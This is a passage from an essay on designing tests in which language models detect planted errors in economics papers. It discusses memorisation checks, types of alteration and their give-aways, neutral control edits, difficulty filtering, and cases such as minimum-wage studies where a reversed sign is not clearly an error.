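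Answers to the missing-coefficient question also need careful interpretation. If the designer blanks out the distance coefficient and the model answers that it is positive, that isn't evidence of recall, because economic theory predicts the same sign. If the model answers "6.2, with a standard error of 1.5", it has almost certainly seen the table.

Ludwig and colleagues used a similar test on prose. They gave GPT-4o the first half of each description of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore any information from after the bill's date, it still completed 330. With financial headlines, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

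Exact reproduction is strong evidence of exposure, but failure to reproduce a text proves little, because a model can benefit from a text it cannot recite. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 showed signs of partial recall on 76.6% of the questions sampled from a popular benchmark and exact recall on none. In a planted-error test, a vague memory that the study found higher prices further from the plant would be enough to spot the altered finding.

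Telling the evaluator to forget the paper won't rule out recall. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models' performance on forecasting questions whose answers they might know with their performance on questions about events after their cut-off. Instructions to ignore later knowledge closed only 48% of the gap. The models' written reasoning often showed no sign of recall even when they seemed to be using a remembered outcome. A well-argued paragraph about buyers' taste for clean air is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator worked out the sign of the effect rather than remembering it.

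### Comparing recognised and unrecognised papers

Once the designer knows which papers the model recognises, the obvious next step is to score the two groups separately. Suppose the evaluator flags 60% of altered summaries and 20% of originals among papers it doesn't recognise. Here are some invented results for the papers it does recognise:

| What memory does | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
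|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 20% |
| Exposes the change | 90% | 5% |
| Hides the change | 30% | 5% |
| Exposes it in half the papers, hides it in the other half | 60% | 5% |

In the last row, the two effects of memory cancel out, so the detection rate looks normal. Recall shows up only as a lower false alarm rate, because the model approves originals it has memorized.

A gap between the groups could have a cause other than memory. Models tend to recognise famous papers, which may also have clearer findings that are easier to check against theory. One way to test this is to run the same items on a model whose training ended before any of the papers became public. If that model also does better on the famous papers, the papers themselves explain at least part of the gap.

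Small tests include too few papers for this comparison. If a model recognised one paper in 14, for example, it would recognise only two of the 28 in the spatial econometrics study.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) makes better use of limited data by replacing the yes-or-no split with a probability. It prompts the model to recall only the direction of an outcome, measures the probability the model assigns to its answer, and uses a regression to test whether forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. This works well for stock returns, whose direction is hard to guess, but less well for regression coefficients, because a model can assign a high probability to distance having a positive sign without having seen the study in training. A better recall question would be about something that can't be predicted from theory, such as the number of house sales in the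 sample.

### Compressibility and surprise

The remaining check doesn't ask the model anything. It measures how well the model predicts the text. Language models assign a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and perplexity summarises how surprised the model is on average:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

If a model gave every token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Low perplexity could mean that the model has memorised the passage, but it could also mean that the passage is repetitive and anyone could predict it. The zlib program, an ordinary tool for compressing files, helps to separate these explanations because it has no training data. The check divides one measure by the other:

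ratio = zlib entropy / perplexity

The zlib entropy is high when a text is hard to compress. A high ratio therefore means that the text has little obvious repetition but the model still predicts it well, which suggests that the model has memorised it.

In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) applied this memorisation check to BrainBench, their test of whether models can tell a real neuroscience abstract from an altered version. For comparison, they also checked the Gettysburg Address, which appears all over the internet. The speech showed signs of memorisation, but the abstracts did not.

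A further comparison weakens that reassurance. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew which scientific articles had been in the training data. The ratios for those articles overlapped heavily with the ratios for articles that had definitely not been there. Luo and colleagues suggest that models store scientific papers as general patterns instead of memorising them. It is just as possible that the ratio can detect a speech repeated thousands of times but not a paper seen once. If so, the BrainBench abstracts would have passed the check whether or not the models had seen them in training.

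Other work on detecting training data supports the more cautious reading. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) concludes that such methods perform poorly, possibly because a single pass over a huge dataset leaves little trace of any one text, and because texts inside and outside the training data are so alike. Where the methods have appeared to work, the comparison may have been unfair. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets used to test them and found that the seen and unseen texts differed so much that a simple classifier based on word counts could tell them apart without using a language model.

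The ratio also requires the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which commercial services often don't provide. It suits prose better than tables, whose digits are hard for any program to predict. For a regression table, it might be more informative to compare the probability the model assigns to the published coefficient, 6.2, with the probabilities it assigns to equally plausible values such as 5.8 or 6.7.

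Luo and colleagues ran two other checks. All the BrainBench abstracts came from 2023, and models did no better on those from early in the year, which were more likely to have circulated before training ended. They also trained small models from scratch on neuroscience literature, leaving out preprints and the test items. The smallest scored 63%, about the same as human experts, and the largest scored 72%. The second check is much stronger evidence than the ratio, because these models could not have memorised the abstracts.

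It still leaves open how they succeeded. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) trained the same kinds of model on 20 years of neuroscience papers with the characters in reverse order, then tested them on reversed abstracts. These models did as well as the ones trained on normal text. Statistical patterns in a field's literature can evidently be enough to pick out the real result. An economics evaluator that hasn't memorized a paper might likewise be relying only on the fact that "distance to plant" usually comes with a plus sign.

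## Making the alteration and its harmless control

Once the original summaries are written, the designer decides what to change in them. Each kind of change tests a different skill, and a careless change may not test economics at all.

### Six kinds of alteration

The simplest edit is to reverse a sign, as in the house-price table. To recognize the error, the evaluator needs to know what buyers want. The edit only works on effects whose direction theory settles. Many effects differ between groups or settings, and *EconCausal* (2025), a test in which models predict the signs of published effects, has a separate category for mixed results.

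When an alteration removes a coefficient's statistical significance, the evaluator has to weigh the sample size against the likely size of the effect. Suppose the altered summary reports that floor area has no significant effect on price in a sample of 2,000 sales. Buyers pay for space, and a sample that large ought to show it, so the evaluator should suspect the data or the model. The same result would be unremarkable with 40 sales.

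The designer can also keep the sign and make the number far too large. In David Card's table, moving the decimal point one place would change the coefficient on schooling from 0.100, or about 10% more pay per year of schooling, to 1.00. Because the outcome is the logarithm of earnings, each year of schooling would then multiply pay by about 2.7, and four years of university by about 55. The sign and the asterisks would still look normal, so to catch the error the evaluator has to work out what the units imply and know roughly what graduates earn.

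Some magnitudes are impossible regardless of the economics. In a spatial lag model, a ρ of 1.3 would make the multiplier 1 / (1 − ρ) negative, so a change that directly raised every house's price would end up lowering every price. An evaluator needs statistical knowledge to spot this. But Zubeldia and colleagues also planted sets of percentages that total more than 100%, which an evaluator can catch by adding them up.

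To test judgment about the choice of variables, the designer must add a bad variable. An absurd one, such as the number of letters in the street name, is easy to spot. The annual property tax bill is a better choice because it seems to belong in a house-price regression. But the town calculates the tax from the value of the house, so the regression would use a version of price to explain price. The coefficient on distance would then capture only the part of the effect that the tax assessor had missed. To see the problem, the evaluator has to consider how the tax is calculated.

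An overstated claim changes a paper's conclusion but not its numbers. For example, an altered version of the study by Currie and colleagues might claim that the 11% fall in house prices they found within half a mile of a new plant applied to the whole county. The evaluator only has to compare the claim with the evidence, which requires no theory of house buyers. Detecting other false claims requires some knowledge of statistics. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics. Their examples include swapping cause and effect, and describing a p-value of 0.20 as strong evidence against the null hypothesis.

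The last kind of alteration deletes something that readers need. For example, a designer might remove Currie and colleagues' statement that all the houses in their study lay within two miles of a plant. The remaining text contains nothing false, so the evaluator has to know what such a study should report and notice that it is missing.

Which skill the test measures depends partly on how much of the paper the evaluator sees. If a designer reverses the sign of a result in a bare summary, the evaluator can catch the error only by using knowledge from outside the text. In a full paper, the original finding, such as prices rising with distance, may remain in the abstract, so the evaluator can catch the error by comparing the two passages.

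Nguyen and colleagues built their test around conflicts of this second sort. A model checked every proposed edit against four questions:

- Does the new passage make sense when read alone?
- Is there something to judge it against, either elsewhere in the paper or in an obvious flaw of method?
- Does the edit conflict with that evidence?
- Is the edit just a typo or a cosmetic change?

They kept an edit only if the first three answers were yes and the fourth was no. Their best system, OpenAIReview running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 91.8% of the errors in three econometrics papers. OpenAIReview is an open-source program that reads a paper passage by passage. Four cheaper models running in the same program averaged 53.2% across all ten econometrics papers in the test. These results are good evidence of careful reading and some knowledge of method, but they show much less about whether a model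 can predict the direction of an economic effect.

### Arithmetic give-aways

A bare summary can contradict itself too, if the designer edits it carelessly. Take an invented study in which a 1% rise in local wages goes with a 0.42% rise in house prices. The table gives the coefficient as 0.42 with a standard error of 0.10 and three asterisks. A designer who wants to make the result insignificant might simply delete the asterisks. But the t-ratio (another name for the t-statistic) is still

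0.42 / 0.10 = 4.2

In a large sample, a t-ratio above about 2.58 is significant at the 1% level. Rounding cannot explain the missing asterisks, because even a coefficient of 0.415 and a standard error of 0.105 would give a t-ratio of 3.95. A short script could flag this item without information about what the variables mean.

To remove the significance properly, the designer has to change the coefficient or its standard error:

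| Version | Coefficient | Standard error | t-ratio | Asterisks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.42 | 0.10 | 4.2 | three | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Asterisks deleted | 0.42 | 0.10 | 4.2 | none | 0.22 to 0.62 |
| Larger standard error | 0.42 | 0.30 | 1.4 | none | −0.17 to 1.01 |
| Smaller coefficient | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | none | −0.08 to 0.32 |
| Sign reversed | −0.42 | 0.10 | −4.2 | three | −0.62 to −0.22 |

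The two consistent ways of removing significance have different economic meanings. With the larger standard error, the data are too noisy to support a conclusion, and the published estimate of 0.42 is still well inside the interval, so an evaluator has little reason to object. With the smaller coefficient, the data rule out any effect much above 0.32. That finding conflicts with any theory that predicts a strong link between wages and house prices. A report that describes both edits as "changed significance" combines two different tests.

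Sign reversals can go wrong in the same way. The designer may put a minus sign on the coefficient and forget the t-ratio or the confidence interval. Tables for spatial models often list an overall effect beside the coefficient. In the earlier example, a coefficient of 3.1 and a ρ of 0.5 gave an overall effect of 6.2, so a table with −3.1 and 6.2 would be inconsistent.

A less obvious give-away comes from the constant. When researchers fit an ordinary regression by least squares, the usual method, the average house in the sample lies exactly on the fitted line. Suppose the summary of the house-price study also lists the sample averages: 4 km from the plant, 150 m² of floor area, 30 years old, and a garage in 60% of cases. The original table then implies an average price of

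95.0 + 6.2 × 4 + 14.8 × 15 − 0.7 × 30 + 4.1 × 0.6 = 323.3 thousand dollars.

Reversing the sign on distance lowers the average price implied by the regression to 273.7. If the summary still lists an average price of 323.3, arithmetic alone shows that the table is wrong. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the constant to 144.6 or leave the averages out of both versions.

Evaluators that can run code have an advantage in finding such slips. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the same instructions both in a single model call without tools and inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model write and run its own checks. In astrophysics papers, the single call caught 79% of the planted numerical errors and Claude Code caught 91%. Catching these errors is useful to a journal, but it would inflate the score in a test of economic judgment.

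The paper by Arbia and colleagues does not make clear whether their significance edits left contradictions of this kind. In general, an evaluator that relies on arithmetic give-aways should do better on removed significance than on reversed signs, even though a reversed sign conflicts with theory far more. Its written objections should mention standard errors and asterisks but hardly discuss buyers. The designer can also test for this directly by replacing the variable names with letters, because an evaluator that still flags "Variable A: 0.42 (0.10)" cannot be using economics.

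### Rules for a consistent edit

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, set four requirements for the edits in their test. An edit should damage the soundness of the paper, change nothing else, read plausibly, and belong to a varied set. For a regression table, those requirements lead to some more specific rules:

- Pick a coefficient that the data estimate precisely, and write down the theoretical argument for its sign before editing it.
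- When reversing a sign, also reverse the t-ratio. Reverse both ends of the confidence interval and swap them. Leave the standard error, p-value and asterisks alone.
- When removing significance, change the coefficient or the standard error first, then recalculate everything that depends on it.
- Look for quantities that other parts of the summary derive from the edited number, such as overall effects in a spatial model. If pay depends on experience and experience squared, for example, the two coefficients together determine the age at which pay peaks.
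- Correct every sentence that mentions the old result, or remove those sentences from both versions.
- Keep the number of decimal places and the style of the asterisks the same.
- Across the whole set, turn about as many negative signs positive as positive signs negative, so that a dislike of minus signs earns nothing.

The designer should run the same consistency check on the originals. Published tables contain errors too, and heavy rounding can make a sound table look wrong. A coefficient printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 could have a true t-ratio anywhere from 1 to 5. An evaluator may have good reason to flag such an original, but the test would count the flag as a false alarm.

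Edits made by software also need checking. Zubeldia and colleagues had a language model propose each edit and accepted it only after it passed an automatic check. Nguyen and colleagues audited 40 of their planted errors by hand and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. Some of the bad ones were malformed numbers. In one case, the software replaced only part of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and produced "5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶". An evaluator can flag that as garbled without understanding what the number measures.

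Letting a model choose where to put the error adds a bias. Nguyen and colleagues compared the equations their model altered with all those it could have altered, and found that it disproportionately chose long equations and ones later in the paper. In an economics test, a model might similarly tend to choose the coefficients that are easiest for it to reason about, which would make the items easier for other models too. A fixed rule, such as always editing the coefficient mentioned first in the study's aim, avoids this bias.

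The number of errors in each text also matters, because when errors are dense, one can contradict another, and an evaluator that has already found several has good reason to look for more. Nguyen and colleagues planted a median of 46 errors per paper. Zubeldia and colleagues divided 12 errors among three copies of each paper, so that no copy had more than four, which they thought was closer to a typical real paper. A summary with one table has room for only one error.

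### Give-aways in the wording

Edits to prose can also stand out by their style. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, used a language model to insert 1,164 contradictions into AI conference papers. Human raters read 50 of them and judged that 34% did not flow from the neighbouring sentences and 8% sounded obviously AI-written. Poor flow is hard to avoid, since even a contradiction written by a person disrupts a passage.

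Teo and colleagues point out that clumsy wording should make their test easier, so it doesn't excuse the low scores of the older reviewing systems they tried. But clumsy wording can also produce a high score. This is a particular concern when the evaluator comes from the same family as the model that wrote the edits, because it may recognize that model's phrasing.

Changing tables mostly avoids the problem, because a reversed sign doesn't reveal the model's writing style. When the designer must change sentences, one remedy is to have the same model rewrite the corresponding sentences in the original without changing their meaning. Any trace of the model's style will then appear in both versions.

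### Neutral edits

A neutral edit rewrites the original without changing the science. It shows how much an evaluator reacts to editing itself. Suppose an evaluator flags 20% of untouched originals, 45% of neutrally edited summaries and 60% of altered ones. It flags altered summaries 40 percentage points more often than originals, but 25 of those points also appear with neutral edits, which leaves 15 for the planted error.

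For a regression table, the designer could reorder the rows or convert kilometres to miles, which changes the distance coefficient from 6.2 to 10.0 and its standard error from 1.5 to 2.4. A better control imitates the planted error without changing the finding. If the table replaces distance with "proximity", defined as ten minus the distance in kilometres, the coefficient becomes −6.2 and the constant rises to 157, but the result still shows that houses near the plant sell for less. An evaluator that reacts only to the minus sign will flag both this version and the altered one, while one that uses the definition will flag only the altered one.

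Rewording is not always neutral. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs*, Matera (2025) used a language model to rewrite executives' remarks to investors about company results, changing the tone but not the numbers. He then fed the rewritten remarks to a statistical model that predicts analysts' forecasts, and more optimistic wording raised the predicted forecasts. A supposedly neutral edit that turns "prices rise with distance" into "prices clearly rise with distance" strengthens the claim, so an evaluator would be right to respond to it.

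Dycke and Gurevych used neutral edits on a large scale. They took 133 papers from AI and language-processing conferences and treated each as a chain of support, in which a method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support a finding. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, mapped out each paper's chain and then broke it in one of three places:

- It overstated or distorted a finding by turning a correlation into a cause, reversing a causal direction or dropping a condition.
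- It added something to a conclusion that the experiments did not support. One paper reported a 5% gain in accuracy, and the altered version also claimed "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- It weakened or negated a result, so that the authors' conclusion no longer followed. In one table, a score of 0.907 became 0.807.

Another small model, Microsoft's Phi-4, made most of the neutral versions. Some switched sentences between active and passive voice, or spelling between American and British. Others added minor language mistakes, or altered the spacing and moved tables to the end. There were 391 damaging versions and 540 neutral ones. The neutral versions changed somewhat more text on average, so the amount of editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaging ones.

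Three postgraduate researchers checked 92 damaging examples from ten papers. They judged that 90% of the edits compromised the paper's soundness, 91% were plausible and 79% changed no more than necessary. Their agreement about soundness was weak, at 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed over edits such as inserting the word "significant", which may or may not be a statistical claim. One of the two authors also read ten neutral versions of each type and found that all had kept their meaning.

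Each reviewing system then reviewed the original papers and both kinds of edited paper. Dycke and Gurevych measured how the reviews changed from the original to the edited version in the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. If a system notices faulty reasoning, damaging edits should change these features more than neutral edits do.

Five of the systems were general models given a reviewing prompt: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, a smaller DeepSeek reasoning model and Phi-4. TreeReviewer had several copies of GPT-4o-mini examine different aspects of a paper and discuss them. Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer used models that their developers had trained further on peer reviews.

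In none of these systems did damaging edits change the reviews significantly more than neutral edits did, on any of the three measures.

To make sure that the method could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial reviewer called the oracle. It paraphrased GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper, and for versions with damaging edits it added a comment about the planted error and lowered the score. The difference was significant on all three measures. On a scale that divides the extra effect of damaging edits by the usual variation after neutral ones, the oracle scored 1.70 and the best real system scored 0.13.

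The oracle shows that the method can detect a reviewer that always responds to the error, but not that it can detect one that responds occasionally. The real systems also varied much more than the oracle, which only paraphrased. When GPT-4o-mini compared the points in reviews of an original and its neutral version, 27% to 57% were shared, depending on the system. That much variation could easily hide a modest reaction to planted errors.

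The lack of an effect on average reviews is weak evidence that the models would miss an error if asked to check the reasoning. The prompts asked for a review, and the analysis did not check whether the review mentioned the planted error. A model could have noticed the error and raised it in place of a complaint about the sample, leaving the number of soundness comments unchanged and perhaps the score too. Dycke and Gurevych measured average reactions on purpose, because a real review weighs many things and cannot list every flaw. Their result is still a serious warning about accepting automatic reviews as they come.

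The models were also from 2025 or earlier. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the planted errors when given a single prompt asking for every issue in a paper, with no special software around it. The two tests used different errors and prompts, so comparing their results does not measure progress. But the 2025 finding no longer supports a general claim that language models overlook faulty reasoning.

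### Making the errors hard enough

A test can't compare evaluators usefully if they all catch nearly everything, as they did with the first set of errors Litvak planted. He had listed 62 kinds of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to unjustified causal claims. For the harder final set, he removed a statistical transformation that one paper's method required and the sentence in another paper that explained how the researchers had calculated their main outcome.

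Economics papers offer many chances to do the same. Without the statement that earnings are in logarithms, a reader of Card's table could not tell whether 0.100 means 10% more pay or ten cents more an hour.

The best single system caught 71 errors, and all 11 systems and settings together caught 93. The general-purpose models caught 91 of these, and two commercial reviewing tools added the other two. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems. How hard an error is to catch evidently depends on the system. Pooling would presumably also have combined the systems' unfounded objections.

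Every system missed the same seven deletions. One of these removed a paper's statement about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting data) and its assurance that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, readers cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and published the one that worked. Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly ask about this. He may be right, but plenty of sound papers lack such a statement, and he did not give the papers to human reviewers. He also spot-checked the planted errors instead of verifying all 100 by hand, and one or two doubtful items among only seven would matter.

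Deleting text therefore makes a test harder by changing what it measures. Noticing that something is missing is a different skill from recognising a wrong answer, and models seem to be particularly bad at it. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models struggled to identify the text removed from a document even when they also had the complete version. An economist who wants harder items that still test judgment about magnitudes could make the error less extreme. Changing Card's coefficient to 0.25 instead of 1.00 would imply 28% more pay per year of schooling, which is still far too high but less obviously wrong.

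### Automatic insertion and filtering

In FLAWS, Xi and colleagues automated the search for difficult errors. They started with 623 machine-learning papers and used Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to insert the errors. The model first listed a paper's main claims that evidence could in principle refute. For each claim, it then rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Early attempts often produced superficial mistakes, so Xi and colleagues told the models that each error had to be a conceptual flaw, fit the surrounding text and be detectable from the paper alone.

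Most of the work went into filtering the edits. A fresh copy of the inserting model first discarded edits whose wording openly stated that they were errors or only repeated a limitation already stated in the paper, then any it judged too easy. Software put the remaining edits into the papers. The model, told that each paper contained an error, then tried to find it, and Xi and colleagues threw out every error it found.

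| Errors remaining after each stage | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Passed the validity check | 4,008 | 9,105 |
| Not judged too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Matched to the right passage | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Not found by the inserting model | 1,560 | 632 |
| In a paper that still compiled as a PDF | 1,287 | 468 |
| One chosen per paper | 448 | 265 |

GPT-5 did best of the five models that took the finished test. It located 39.1% of the errors when allowed to name up to ten suspect passages per paper. Because the filters had removed errors that a strong model finds easily, this figure does not estimate how many errors GPT-5 would find in an ordinary flawed paper. On the errors Gemini had written, GPT-5 scored 44.0%.

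GPT-5 also found 30.9% of the errors it had written itself, even though a copy of it had already missed all of them. Chance explains part of this, as a model's answers vary from run to run. The final scoring was also more lenient. During filtering, an error counted as found only if the quoted passage closely matched the altered text, while the final test also counted an error if a judging model classified it as found.

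Filtering for difficulty risks keeping invalid items, since an "error" that no model can find may not be an error. Xi and colleagues had human annotators check 59 errors from each inserting model, and the annotators judged 90% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-5's to be valid. Most of the invalid ones restated an assumption or pointed out a limitation that the paper already had.

The danger would be greater when the alteration reverses the sign of an economic finding. In FLAWS, the rest of the paper usually contains the evidence that an inserted passage is wrong, but a bare regression table doesn't. If a designer applied the same filter to house-price summaries, a good model would spot the reversed distance coefficient at once, and the filter would remove it. The reversed garage coefficient, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, would probably survive as a "hard" item, and the test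 would then penalise evaluators for rightly accepting it.

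## Deciding what counts as an economic error

In most planted-error tests, the answer key marks a table as unsound if the designer altered it and sound otherwise. But an altered table can still be reasonable, as the garage coefficient shows, and a published table can be wrong, sometimes with the same kind of error a designer would plant.

In 2009 the economist Richard Tol published a table of estimates of how climate change would affect human welfare. Tol explains in *Correction and Update* (2014) that two of the estimates had lost their minus signs, so losses appeared as gains. Retraction Watch reports in *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change* that the journal later had to publish another correction, after readers pointed out further problems. If a test designer had reversed one of those two signs in the 2009 table, the change would have corrected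 an error. The test would then have given a score of zero to an evaluator that correctly objected to the original and accepted the altered version.

Mistakes like Tol's are probably rare in a set of 28 tables. The labels on the altered versions are the bigger worry, because a reversed sign can mean several things.

### From impossible to merely different

Some reversed signs are mathematically impossible. In a regression with only one explanatory variable, the coefficient equals the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that the coefficient therefore always has the same sign as the correlation, since a variance is never negative. If a table reports a correlation of 0.4 between distance and price but a coefficient of −6.2 from a regression of price on distance alone, one of the numbers is wrong, regardless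 of house buyers' preferences.

A reversed sign may instead contradict theory, as in the altered house-price table, where buyers seem to pay extra for dirty air.

Other signs are only surprising. The negative coefficient on Kennedy's family room looks odd until one remembers that the regression holds floor area constant.

Finally, the altered sign may differ from the published one without being an economic error, because theory allows either sign and competent researchers have found both. An evaluator has no reason to object to such a table, but it loses a point under the usual answer key for not objecting.

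### Minimum wages and jobs

Good studies differ on whether minimum wages raise or lower employment, the best-known disagreement over the sign of an economic effect. In a simple competitive market, employers hire fewer people when a minimum wage makes each one more expensive. Suppose, though, that a café pays four workers $12 an hour and would have to offer $13 to attract a fifth. If it must pay everyone the same, the fifth worker costs $17 an hour, which is $13 in wages plus a $1 raise for each of the other four. A legal minimum of $13 gives the four their raise anyway, so the fifth now costs only $13, and the café may hire more people. Economists call this kind of employer power monopsony. IZA World of Labor's *Employment effects of minimum wages* confirms that in the monopsony model a minimum wage can sometimes raise employment.

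Published estimates of the minimum wage's effect on employment differ in sign. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, found a positive effect in 23 of 56 published US studies, or 41%. A review by Neumark and Shirley found positive effects in 19 of 69, or 28%. The two teams agree on the sign for 33 of the 36 studies they share, so the gap comes almost entirely from the studies that only one team included.

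Even studies that use the same data can reach different conclusions. A 2019 study by Cengiz, Dube and colleagues followed 138 minimum wage increases in the United States and found no loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, generally found significant job losses using the same data sources and the same event-study design, which compares states before and after an increase with states that had none.

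The choice of outcome variable mattered. The 2019 study divided employment by the state's current population, and Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez find that population also tends to fall after a minimum wage increase. If employment falls by 2% and population by 3%, the ratio rises by about 1% even though jobs have disappeared. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez also counted jobs paying far above or below the new minimum, which the 2019 study had assumed would be unaffected.

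The dispute continues. Dube's *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade* compares states that raised their minimum wage with states that kept the federal one, using data up to 2025. Restaurant pay rose by about 7.7% more in the states that raised it, while restaurant employment changed by 0.3%, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

If a designer reverses the sign of the employment effect in one of these studies, the altered result is one that a respected economist might report in a real paper. An evaluator that accepts both versions is right. To flag only the altered one, it would have to remember the original paper or follow the majority of the literature.

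An evaluator could earn points just by favoring the more common sign. If a designer reversed the sign of the finding in all 56 US studies, an evaluator that flagged every positive employment effect would flag 23 of the originals (41%) and 33 of the altered versions (59%). The 18-point gap would look like a modest ability to tell altered findings from originals, even though it came entirely from the imbalance in signs.

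In minimum wage studies, the effect on pay is a better target for a planted error. Dube and Zipperer include a study in their collection only if it shows that the minimum wage raised the average pay of the workers concerned, because otherwise it is hard to attribute any change in employment to the policy. Reversing the sign on pay would create a much stronger planted error, since a law that forces up the lowest wages should not make average pay fall among the same workers.

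### How predictable are published signs?

Minimum wages might be an unusually contentious case. *EconCausal* shows more broadly how often related studies disagree. Its current version contains 10,490 results from 2,595 papers in leading economics and finance journals. For each result, a model reads a short description of the setting, the cause and the outcome, then chooses one of four answers: positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed.

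The 19 models tested averaged 69% on economics questions and 67% on finance questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84% and 83%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 47%, so the models did more than match vocabulary.

In a second task, the model also gets a related study and its sign, and must give the sign in the new setting. Across 415 such pairs, the models averaged 74.75% accuracy. Accuracy was 44.27% on the 124 pairs where the two studies reported different signs and 87.74% on the rest.

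Part of this drop came from showing the models the related study. When they saw it, 44% of their answers on the 124 pairs repeated its sign. Accuracy on those pairs was 55.81% after the researchers removed the related study, still much lower than the 83.32% the models scored on the other pairs. Results on which studies disagree seem to be harder to predict from the setting alone.

The averages also include some very small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on the 124 pairs, while Qwen3 8B scored 14%. None of the 19 models is among the leading models of December 2026, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best evaluators can now do and are more useful as evidence about economics.

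Of the 415 pairs of studies, 50 (12%) had opposite signs. In another 74 (18%), the disagreement involved a null or mixed result. So even in top journals, studies of comparable questions often disagree, and more often about whether there is a clear effect than about its direction. A label based on changed significance is therefore less reliable than one based on a changed sign. The percentages are rough because a language model decided which studies were comparable. Three economists checked ten of its decisions, and the majority view matched the model's on eight.

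*EconCausal*'s labels follow each paper's preferred estimate. Three economics professors, two of whom co-wrote the benchmark, checked 206 entries and gave the sign at least two points out of three in 98% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels match the papers, but it doesn't show whether the papers are right. A planted-error test, unlike a test of prediction, needs to settle that too, because it treats every departure from the published result as a fault.

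The same three economists tried the prediction tasks, answering ten questions on each. On the first task they averaged 36% in economics and 70% in finance, while the commercial models averaged 56% and 92% on the same questions. Thirty answers are far too few to rank people against machines, and the questions were not matched to the economists' specialities. Still, if a trained economist who knows the setting can't say which sign was published, the opposite sign seems unlikely to be an obvious error.

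### Three kinds of null result

The models did worst on null results, answering correctly only about 19% of the time on average across *EconCausal*'s question sets. They tended to predict an effect instead.

An evaluator that expects every cause to have an effect could appear skilled in a planted-error test. If the designer chooses papers with clear findings and makes some coefficients insignificant, the evaluator will object to the altered tables and get credit each time. It would also object to sound studies that found no effect, but the test would not reveal this unless its originals included such studies.

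The low score is partly due to how *EconCausal* labels findings. It records "no effect" whenever the preferred estimate is not statistically significant, however noisy the data. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez quote three estimates from earlier work that would all receive this label. Each is an own-wage elasticity, the percentage change in employment when the minimum wage raises pay by 1%.

| Workers and method | Own-wage elasticity | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
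|---|---|---|---|
| Low-wage jobs, event study | 0.018 | 0.056 | −0.09 to 0.13 |
| Restaurants, event study | −0.03 | 0.15 | −0.33 to 0.27 |
| Restaurants, older method and longer period | −0.52 | 0.35 | −1.22 to 0.18 |

Dube and Zipperer call an elasticity small if it is less negative than −0.4 and large if it is more negative than −0.8. The first estimate rules out anything but small job losses. The last estimate is compatible with severe losses, no losses, or a slight gain. Only the first gives an evaluator much reason to object, and only if theory predicted a big effect.

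### Predicting a result and detecting an error

A model can predict a sign by picking the most likely one, but to detect an error it has to decide whether the given sign is too unlikely to accept without an explanation.

Suppose an evaluator assigns a 60% probability to a coefficient being positive. It should predict "positive" if asked, but it should also accept a reported negative coefficient, because it gave that outcome a 40% chance. If it had assigned 98%, it should object to the negative coefficient. A model with mediocre predictions could therefore detect errors reliably, provided it was confident only when it was likely to be right.

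Models don't always recognize when an answer depends on the setting. *EconCausal* gave GPT-4o the cause and outcome without the setting and let it answer "unknown". It gave that answer to only 7% of the economics questions and 9% of the finance questions. An evaluator that guesses this readily will tend to flag any result that differs from its guess. GPT-4o is now an old model, but designers can easily repeat the check on newer ones.

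A model can also predict a finding correctly because it remembers the paper. Given only the setting, cause and outcome, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 78% of a sample of 68 papers. Across the 19 models, there was no reliable link between naming a paper and correctly predicting the sign of its effect, which is some reassurance about *EconCausal*'s scores.

A referee can often detect an error without being able to predict the study's result. For example, a referee who does not know whether a training programme raised earnings can still see that the study had no comparison group.

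### Signs in spatial models

In the models that Arbia and colleagues chose for their test, the sign of a single coefficient may also fail to show an effect's direction, even when theory clearly predicts that direction.

A spatial Durbin model can be written as

y = ρWy + βx + θWx + error

W is a table of weights showing which places are neighbours. With row-standardised weights, each place's weights add up to one, so Wy is the average outcome among its neighbours and Wx is the average of their characteristic x. *Modeling Commuter Mobility in Stockholm* (2026) gives the full set of effects of x on y, in which every place can influence every other:

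(I − ρW)⁻¹(βI + θW)

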